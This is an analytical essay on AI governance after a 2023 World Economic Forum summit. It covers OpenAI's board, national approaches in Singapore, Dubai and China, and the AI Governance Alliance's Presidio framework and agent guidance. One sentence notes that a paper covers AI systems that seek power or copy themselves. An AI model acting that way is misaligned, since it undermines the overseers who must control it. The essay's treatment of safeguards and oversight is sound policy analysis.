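The charity's board used its control to dismiss Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back in under a week. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to remove him, then resigned, as Longterm Wiki's *Helen Toner* records. The board had the legal power to put the mission first, but it could not uphold its decision against the employees and investors the company depended on.

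In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint the company's board and a stake of about 26%, slightly less than Microsoft's. OpenAI's *Sam Altman on Building the Future of AI* (2026) describes the company as still "governed by the nonprofit", which is true in that the foundation appoints the board, although it owns only a minority of the company.

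Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board, argued in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, that labs should pause further algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. He was speaking as a private citizen, but the charity might one day have to decide on such a pause, which would test its control much more than any safety report.

Robinson no longer defends the approach he described in San Francisco. A notice for a public talk, Octet Collaborative's *How Should we use (and build) Generative AI?*, confirms that he is the man who resigned in October 2026. It lists the same earlier posts for OpenAI's head of policy planning as The Org does, one at Apple University and one as a White House consultant.

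Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his resignation essay, in which he wrote that gradual release "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing with the systems' abilities. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* (2026) reports that he now considers government regulation necessary, like that of nuclear power or aviation. This view is close to Givens's comparison with the roads.

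He is one witness, and he wrote about models without building them. But he was sceptical about catastrophic risk when he joined OpenAI, according to Talking Points Memo, so he wasn't looking for reasons to be alarmed. He puts much of the blame on the company's culture rather than on a missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). If he is right, a law that only requires published reports will not fix much. Nuclear regulators, by comparison, also inspect how a plant's staff work.

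### Marking real pictures

Robinson said OpenAI would mark its own output, but his "personal forecast" was that marking real pictures would matter more. A news organisation could sign a photograph cryptographically, so that anyone could check who vouched for it. He didn't think everyone needed a single standard, but social media companies would have to display the result in a way ordinary users could understand.

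Leica, Sony and Nikon have sold cameras that can digitally sign pictures to record their origin, and in 2025 Google began attaching such records to photographs from its Pixel 10 phone. Lawmakers have paid more attention to AI-generated material. China has required labels on it since September 2025, and the EU AI Act includes a duty to mark it. California has passed laws on both generated material and real pictures, and from 2028 it will require makers of new cameras and phones to offer a way to mark real pictures.

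Robinson's reasoning was sound, but signatures have not yet become the main way people judge a picture. Platforms often strip out the signed records, and most real photographs never had them, so viewers can infer very little from a missing signature. Signing can also go wrong, as it did in 2025, when Nikon revoked its certificates after a user got a camera to sign an image from elsewhere. A newspaper can deal with such problems more easily than a bystander who films something important on an old phone.

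### Singapore and Dubai

Gan Kim Yong, Singapore's trade minister, thought fixed rules for everyone would be out of date by the time a government introduced them. Singapore used what he called a sandbox, letting the technology develop under "very light touch regulation", watching it closely, and changing the rules when it found a risk. It also offered AI Verify, a testing tool companies could use to show how well they governed their systems.

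AI Verify was built for older kinds of AI, such as systems that classify images, and could not yet test the large language models that the summit was mostly about. Singapore added a toolkit for those, Project Moonshot, in 2024, and published guidance on AI agents in January 2026. It was also willing to legislate against specific dangers, and banned deepfakes of election candidates in October 2024. Gan's approach has worked reasonably well for risks that appear gradually, but it offers less protection against a risk that does great damage the first time. A small country also can't do much about how foreign companies train their models.

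Belhoul wanted to bring regulators, investors, entrepreneurs and experts together in each sector and let them work out solutions through pilot projects. He said Dubai's leaders delegated risk-taking and accepted failure, much like venture capitalists. Givens replied that it was nice to think of countries as testbeds, but that governments also had to think about people's rights. Belhoul had no specific answer, but said people would need to feel responsible and liable for the information they shared. He did not say who would hold a government agency to account if its experiment failed. The Emirates have stayed with flexible guidance, including a non-binding AI charter in 2024.

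### China and the United States

Xue Lan of Tsinghua University said Chinese AI governance combined general ethical principles set from the top with narrower rules on data, algorithms and fields such as medicine that developed from below. This is broadly accurate, and China has continued to add specific rules without passing a general AI law. He left out political controls, such as the requirement since August 2023 that public chatbots uphold "core socialist values". When Bremmer asked whether AI would do more for China's economic model or its political one, Xue said both.

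He was more direct about the US controls on selling advanced chips to China. He predicted that they would hurt American chip companies and force Chinese developers to find their own solutions. The second prediction has held up better. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in early 2025 after Washington restricted a chip it had designed for China, but demand elsewhere made it the world's most valuable company. Chinese labs learned to get more out of limited hardware. DeepSeek trained the model behind its January 2025 breakthrough on chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier controls.

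Xue also said it was a misconception that China was competing for supremacy in AI, because its companies cared more about useful products. That may be true of many companies, but the government's 2017 plan, which Xue had mentioned, aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

Xue named military AI as a subject for cooperation. Bremmer expected Biden and Xi Jinping, who met near San Francisco that week, to set up talks that included both officials and outside experts. Instead, government officials from both sides met in Geneva in May 2024. They did not hold a second round before Biden left office, but in November 2024 the two presidents reached a narrow agreement on military AI, that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

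Xue expected AI to be governed in the longer term by a "regime complex", the political science term for many bodies that govern parts of the same problem with no hierarchy among them. He thought this might change only if the United States and China compromised and worked with the United Nations. The number of bodies has grown since then. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and a month later the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI governance. In September the American delegate told the Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI.

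## What did the AI Governance Alliance publish?

On 18 January 2024, two months after the summit, the World Economic Forum (2024) released three briefing papers at Davos, one from each of the Alliance's working groups. They covered how to build generative AI safely, how businesses should choose uses for it, and how governments should regulate it. The San Francisco meeting helped lay the groundwork for all three, according to Li in *AI Governance Alliance unveils inaugural report on equitable AI strategies*.

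Forum staff wrote the papers with IBM Consulting and Accenture, which both sell advice on adopting AI. IBM worked on the safety and business papers, and Accenture on the one about regulation. The safety paper, the World Economic Forum's *Presidio AI Framework* (2024), lists seven IBM employees and three Forum staff, followed by 61 working group members who commented on drafts. The members included Sara Hooker, Peter Hallinan and Pilar Manchón, who had all spoken on the frontier panel. They also included Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from technology, and Mark Nitzberg of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Stuart Russell founded at Berkeley. Thirty-nine of the members worked for companies, though none for OpenAI or Anthropic, and none worked for a ministry or regulator.

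### The Presidio AI Framework

The framework is meant to settle who should do what, and when, to make a model safe. It has four main roles. A model creator designs, trains and releases a foundation model. A model adapter tailors it to a particular task. A model user works with it directly through the creator's interface, for example by typing into a chatbot, while an application user uses it through somebody else's product. Validators inside a company and auditors outside it check the model before release.

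A model's lifecycle begins with data management, when the creator decides what kinds of data to use and checks the legal position. Building and release follow. People may then use the model directly, or an adapter may tailor it and integrate it into an application.

At release, the creator chooses how much access to give. The working group described five levels.

| Level | What outsiders get | Main benefit | Main danger |
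|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | No direct access | The creator controls every use and is clearly responsible | Outsiders cannot audit the model |
| Hosted | Use through the creator's own interface | The creator can block sensitive requests and track use | Outsiders learn little about how the model reaches its answers |
| API | A connection for their own software | Outsiders can adapt the model and find weaknesses, while the creator keeps control | Attackers may work out details of the model |
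| Downloadable | Some components, such as the weights | Users can inspect and change the model | Users can bypass safeguards, and the creator can hardly track them |
| Fully open | All the components | The most scrutiny and the widest participation | The highest chance of misuse, and confusion over who is accountable |

The scale comes from a 2023 paper by Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face. Her version also included staged release, in which a developer widens access gradually while watching for problems. The Alliance left this out, although David Robinson of OpenAI had defended much the same approach in San Francisco. A bigger weakness is that the five levels don't depend on how capable a model is, and the framework sets no level of capability above which open release becomes too dangerous.

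The working group highlighted two safeguards for each of three phases. For the building phase, these were red teaming and reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the second method, people rate a model's answers, another model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer uses those predictions to train the main model. The working group warned that red teaming may miss unknown risks and that human ratings can introduce new biases.

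At release, the creator should document the model's data, design and limits, and restrict its use through licences, tracking and filters. During adaptation, the adapter should watch for drift, a gradual change in the quality of the model's output. The adapter should also consider watermarking, which hides a pattern in the output that software can recognise. People can remove some watermarks by paraphrasing the text. Restrictions on use are much harder to enforce once people have downloaded the model's weights.

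### Bringing safeguards forward

The framework's main advice is to "shift left", a term from software engineering for testing a product earlier in its development. The working group proposed three such moves:

- **From release to building:** The creator adds safeguards while building the model, and records facts about its data and training along the way.
- **From adaptation and use to release:** The creator adds further safeguards, rules for use and full documentation at release, so that adapters and users don't have to improvise them.
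- **From application to adaptation:** The adapter builds in protections for the intended use before anyone puts the model into an application.

The paper gives the example of a person who asks for their data to be removed from a model, as the law in some countries allows. Suppose a model has learned a woman's home address from old web pages. Deleting those pages from the training data does not change the weights, so the creator may have to retrain the model, which can be very expensive. Another company that has adapted the model into a customer service chatbot cannot easily remove the address, so it filters the chatbot's answers. A filter that blocks her name may still miss a nickname or a question about who lives at the address. If the creator has published the weights, every downloaded copy still contains the address.

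Stripping out private addresses before training and recording where the data came from would have taken much less work, which is a good argument for shifting left. But neither of the safeguards highlighted for building would have done this. Red teaming might reveal that the model repeats the address, but only after the model has learned it.

Early work helps less with problems that nobody foresees. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) makes a similar case for shifting left but keeps staged deployment and later monitoring as separate phases. It also applies the idea to a catastrophic risk, suggesting research on how to remove from training data any material about making or enhancing pathogens.

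### What did the framework add?

The best-known guidance at the time was the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. It is voluntary, covers every kind of AI, and divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. The Presidio framework was more specific about generative AI, especially about how duties pass from a model's creator to whoever adapts it. But in July 2024 NIST published a supplement on generative AI, with 12 risks and about 200 suggested actions.

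NIST's framework was also easier to turn into practical checks. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Annex Crosswalk Combined with Description from AI Verify Process Checklist* (2024) matches its provisions to steps in Singapore's AI Verify, such as checking how accurately a dataset reflects the real world. The Presidio working group listed subjects that red teaming should cover, including false answers, personal information and toxic content. This partly answers Hooker's complaint that "red teaming" could mean almost anything. But the group did not say how much testing was enough, what result should stop a release, or how to compare safeguards.

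Such judgements are possible, if imperfect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies' safety policies against detailed criteria. One company scored 25% for reporting on its governance because it described its decision-making process but gave too little detail about which bodies were involved. Outsiders learn much less when a company says it follows the Presidio framework, because there are no agreed criteria for deciding that a company has failed to follow it. The working group promised a fuller list of safeguards and a checklist for putting the framework into practice.

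### Choosing business uses

The World Economic Forum's *Unlocking Value from Generative AI* (2024) recommends that companies put each proposed use through three "gates", in any order. At the business impact gate, companies check whether the use serves their goals, such as by speeding up existing work or solving a problem people could not solve before. The operational readiness gate covers skilled staff, computing power, good data and a way for users to report errors. The investment strategy gate covers cost, regulation, and whether to build a model, buy one or use an open one. Companies then pursue the best ideas and keep working on the rest.

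Once a company has chosen its uses of AI, the paper advises it to weigh their wider effects, including lost jobs, false answers and energy consumption. The paper warns that clerical work is especially exposed to automation and that women have traditionally held many of those jobs. It recommends an ethics council, honest communication, a plan for spreading successful uses, and training for staff.

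The order is odd because a company considers these effects in earnest only after picking its favourite projects, which it may then be reluctant to drop. Shifting left would mean asking about harm at the gates. The gates also have no scores or pass marks, and the paper leaves "internal metrics for responsibility" to future work.

Its evidence is weak too. Five of the six success stories involve companies whose staff contributed to the paper, and most of the endnotes for them cite the companies' own announcements. One story is about Brex, a corporate credit card company whose AI assistant fully handled 51% of card swipes. The paper doesn't give the assistant's error rate.

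### Comparing national rules

The World Economic Forum's *Generative AI Governance* (2024) had a wider group of contributors, including Alexandra Reeve Givens, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, and more than a dozen government officials. It sorts national policies into four types. The EU's AI Act is risk-based, with stricter duties for systems that could do more harm. China's 2023 measures on generative AI are rules-based, with detailed requirements. Canada's voluntary code is principles-based and leaves companies to work out the details. Japan's guidelines are outcomes-based, so companies can choose how to reach a measurable result.

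The paper admitted that these types overlap. The types also don't show whether rules are binding, which matters more to most companies. The European and Chinese rules were binding or about to become so, while the Canadian and Japanese ones were voluntary.

A table then sets out both sides of the two disputes that had divided the summit. The first is about existential risk. Some people fear losing control of AI, while others object, as Ng had on stage, that the subject is a distraction. The second is about whether to put present harms first. Supporters point out that these harms fall hardest on vulnerable groups, and some think that dealing with them will deal with later dangers too. Opponents reply that long-term risks may then be neglected.

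The table covers the benefits and dangers of open source that the frontier panel had discussed. It also describes closed models as easier to repair but as concentrating power in a few rich companies.

The table favours neither side, which is fair to readers new to the subject and probably the only version this group of contributors could have accepted. It is less useful to a minister deciding what to fund, because it includes no estimates of likelihood or damage and no explanation of what evidence should change anyone's mind.

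The paper is more definite about interoperability, which means making different countries' rules compatible so companies don't face conflicting demands. It calls for shared technical standards and for regulatory sandboxes like Singapore's. It also warns that countries may ignore international standards if they had no part in writing them.

The paper then turns to the Global South, its term for under-represented countries in Africa, Latin America, the Pacific and parts of Asia. Many of them lack computing power, training data in local languages, specialists and well-funded regulators. The paper cites a study of 193 countries in which 114, almost all from the Global South, had no national AI strategy. China, the EU and North America were producing 46% of policy and governance frameworks, compared with 2.4% for Africa. The paper calls for poorer countries to help govern AI, not just supply cheap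 digital labour or buy the products, but it does not say who would pay for the computing power.

### Should the Forum do this work?

Critics objected to how the Forum works long before it began working on generative AI. When the Forum signed a partnership with the United Nations in 2019, hundreds of civil society groups wrote to the UN secretary-general to protest that the deal gave corporations privileged access. Harris Gleckman, a former UN official, has argued that multistakeholder bodies lack democratic accountability because whoever convenes them can choose the participants, and voters cannot remove those participants.

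Both objections could be raised against the AI Governance Alliance. Executives from IBM and Accenture signed the foreword to the papers with two from the Forum, according to the Alliance. The governance paper mentions the criticism that technical standards can move regulatory power from governments to private companies, but its only response is that standards are increasingly important.

The World Economic Forum's later paper, *Governance in the Age of Generative AI* (2024), argues that no single group knows enough and that regulators cannot manage alone. It says companies are closest to the technology, civil society groups know how it affects the people they represent, and academics can do independent research. Li also described the Alliance as a way to bring in countries that might otherwise fall further behind.

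This is a convincing reason to consult companies, but not to let them help write the advice. The EU took a different approach with its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it, and companies were among the roughly 1,000 participants who could comment.

The October 2024 paper concedes much of the criticism. It says that civil society groups often join discussions late, in small numbers and with little influence, and that the public may fear undue influence by companies. It recommends term limits for advisory boards, disclosure of companies' role in joint research, and funding for civil society groups to do their own assessments. The Forum addressed this advice to governments, but much of it would also apply to the Alliance.

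### From governance to adoption

The same paper contains the Alliance's most detailed advice on regulation, which is that governments should first see what existing laws can do, then work with outside groups and prepare for future developments. The paper is strong on conflicts between laws. For example, privacy rules require a bank to collect as little personal data as possible, while rules against money laundering require it to investigate its clients thoroughly. The paper also covers dangers that the summit's panels had mostly avoided, including AI systems that seek power or copy themselves, but it doesn't say what a regulator should do on finding such a system.

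The Alliance then focused more on helping companies. *Advancing Responsible AI Innovation*, a playbook the World Economic Forum published in September 2025, offers nine "plays" for putting principles into practice. It reports a survey by Accenture and Stanford University in which fewer than 1% of 1,500 companies had fully put responsible AI into operation. Most had not got far beyond a written strategy. The share with systematic measures had risen from 14% to 19% in a year, but the share with only ad hoc efforts had risen too, from 8% to 14%. The two samples differed in size, so these changes may not be exact.

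Between that report and May 2026, the Alliance changed its name to the AI Global Alliance. The World Economic Forum's *About the AI Global Alliance* uses the new name even for the launch in June 2023. An older description by the Forum mentioned "developing safeguards against worst-case scenarios". According to the Forum's *AI Global Alliance*, the group now works on seven subjects. These include governance and technical safeguards, but most of the others concern industry, energy and national competitiveness. The new name reflects a change in emphasis, as did the change from "Safety" to "Action" in the governments' summits.

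The Alliance published seven reports in the first half of 2026, on subjects including AI infrastructure and business models. Its size is unclear because one of its web pages lists 603 members from over 500 organisations, while another lists more than 1,200 individual members from over 600 organisations.

The Alliance's most practical safety work is now on agents. The World Economic Forum (2025) advised companies to introduce an agent as carefully as a new employee. The Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), written with the consultancy Capgemini, adds that the comparison is limited because an agent has no moral responsibility and no reputation to protect. It proposes keeping a written record of what each agent may do. For example, a shop might let an agent issue small refunds alone, require a person's approval for large ones, and forbid it to change a customer's bank details. Before launch,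 engineers must give the agent only the access it needs and test that they can pause it and reverse its actions. Giving the agent more authority requires new evidence and a new signature.

Jeremy Jurgens had asked for something similar on stage in 2023, when he wanted human approval to depend on the stakes. Hallinan, Manchón, Mallah and Nitzberg contributed again, this time with someone from OpenAI.

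The playbook's appendix also resembles the checklist promised in 2024. For each step, it lists an owner, the conditions for completion and the evidence required. But it is for companies that deploy agents, not companies that build models. According to the playbook, many agents in one company may share a foundation model, so a single flaw could affect them all. The company can watch for such a flaw, but usually only the model's creator can fix it. No title in the World Economic Forum's *Our Reports* suggests a checklist for model creators.

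### Did anyone adopt the proposals?

When the three papers came out, the World Economic Forum quoted ministers from the United Arab Emirates and Rwanda, who praised the Alliance but didn't promise to adopt anything in the papers. Rwanda's minister also announced a summit on AI in Africa, to be held with the Forum. At the summit, held in Kigali in 2025, the Alliance and the Japanese government ran a workshop on codes of conduct.

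Baig and Khan (2024) explained the framework for the software company Securiti in *The Presidio AI Framework*, and the compliance firm Schellman explained it to its customers in *WEF AI Governance Alliance Briefing Papers*. In October 2024, the Forum recommended the framework to governments alongside NIST's.

All this is evidence that the papers got attention, but not that any government or company changed what it did because of them. For its 2025 playbook, the Alliance often took ideas from companies and governments and presented them as examples for others. The telecoms company Telefónica had built its AI rules on its existing privacy system and on work towards EU requirements, and Dubai had created its own seal for companies whose claims about AI were genuine.
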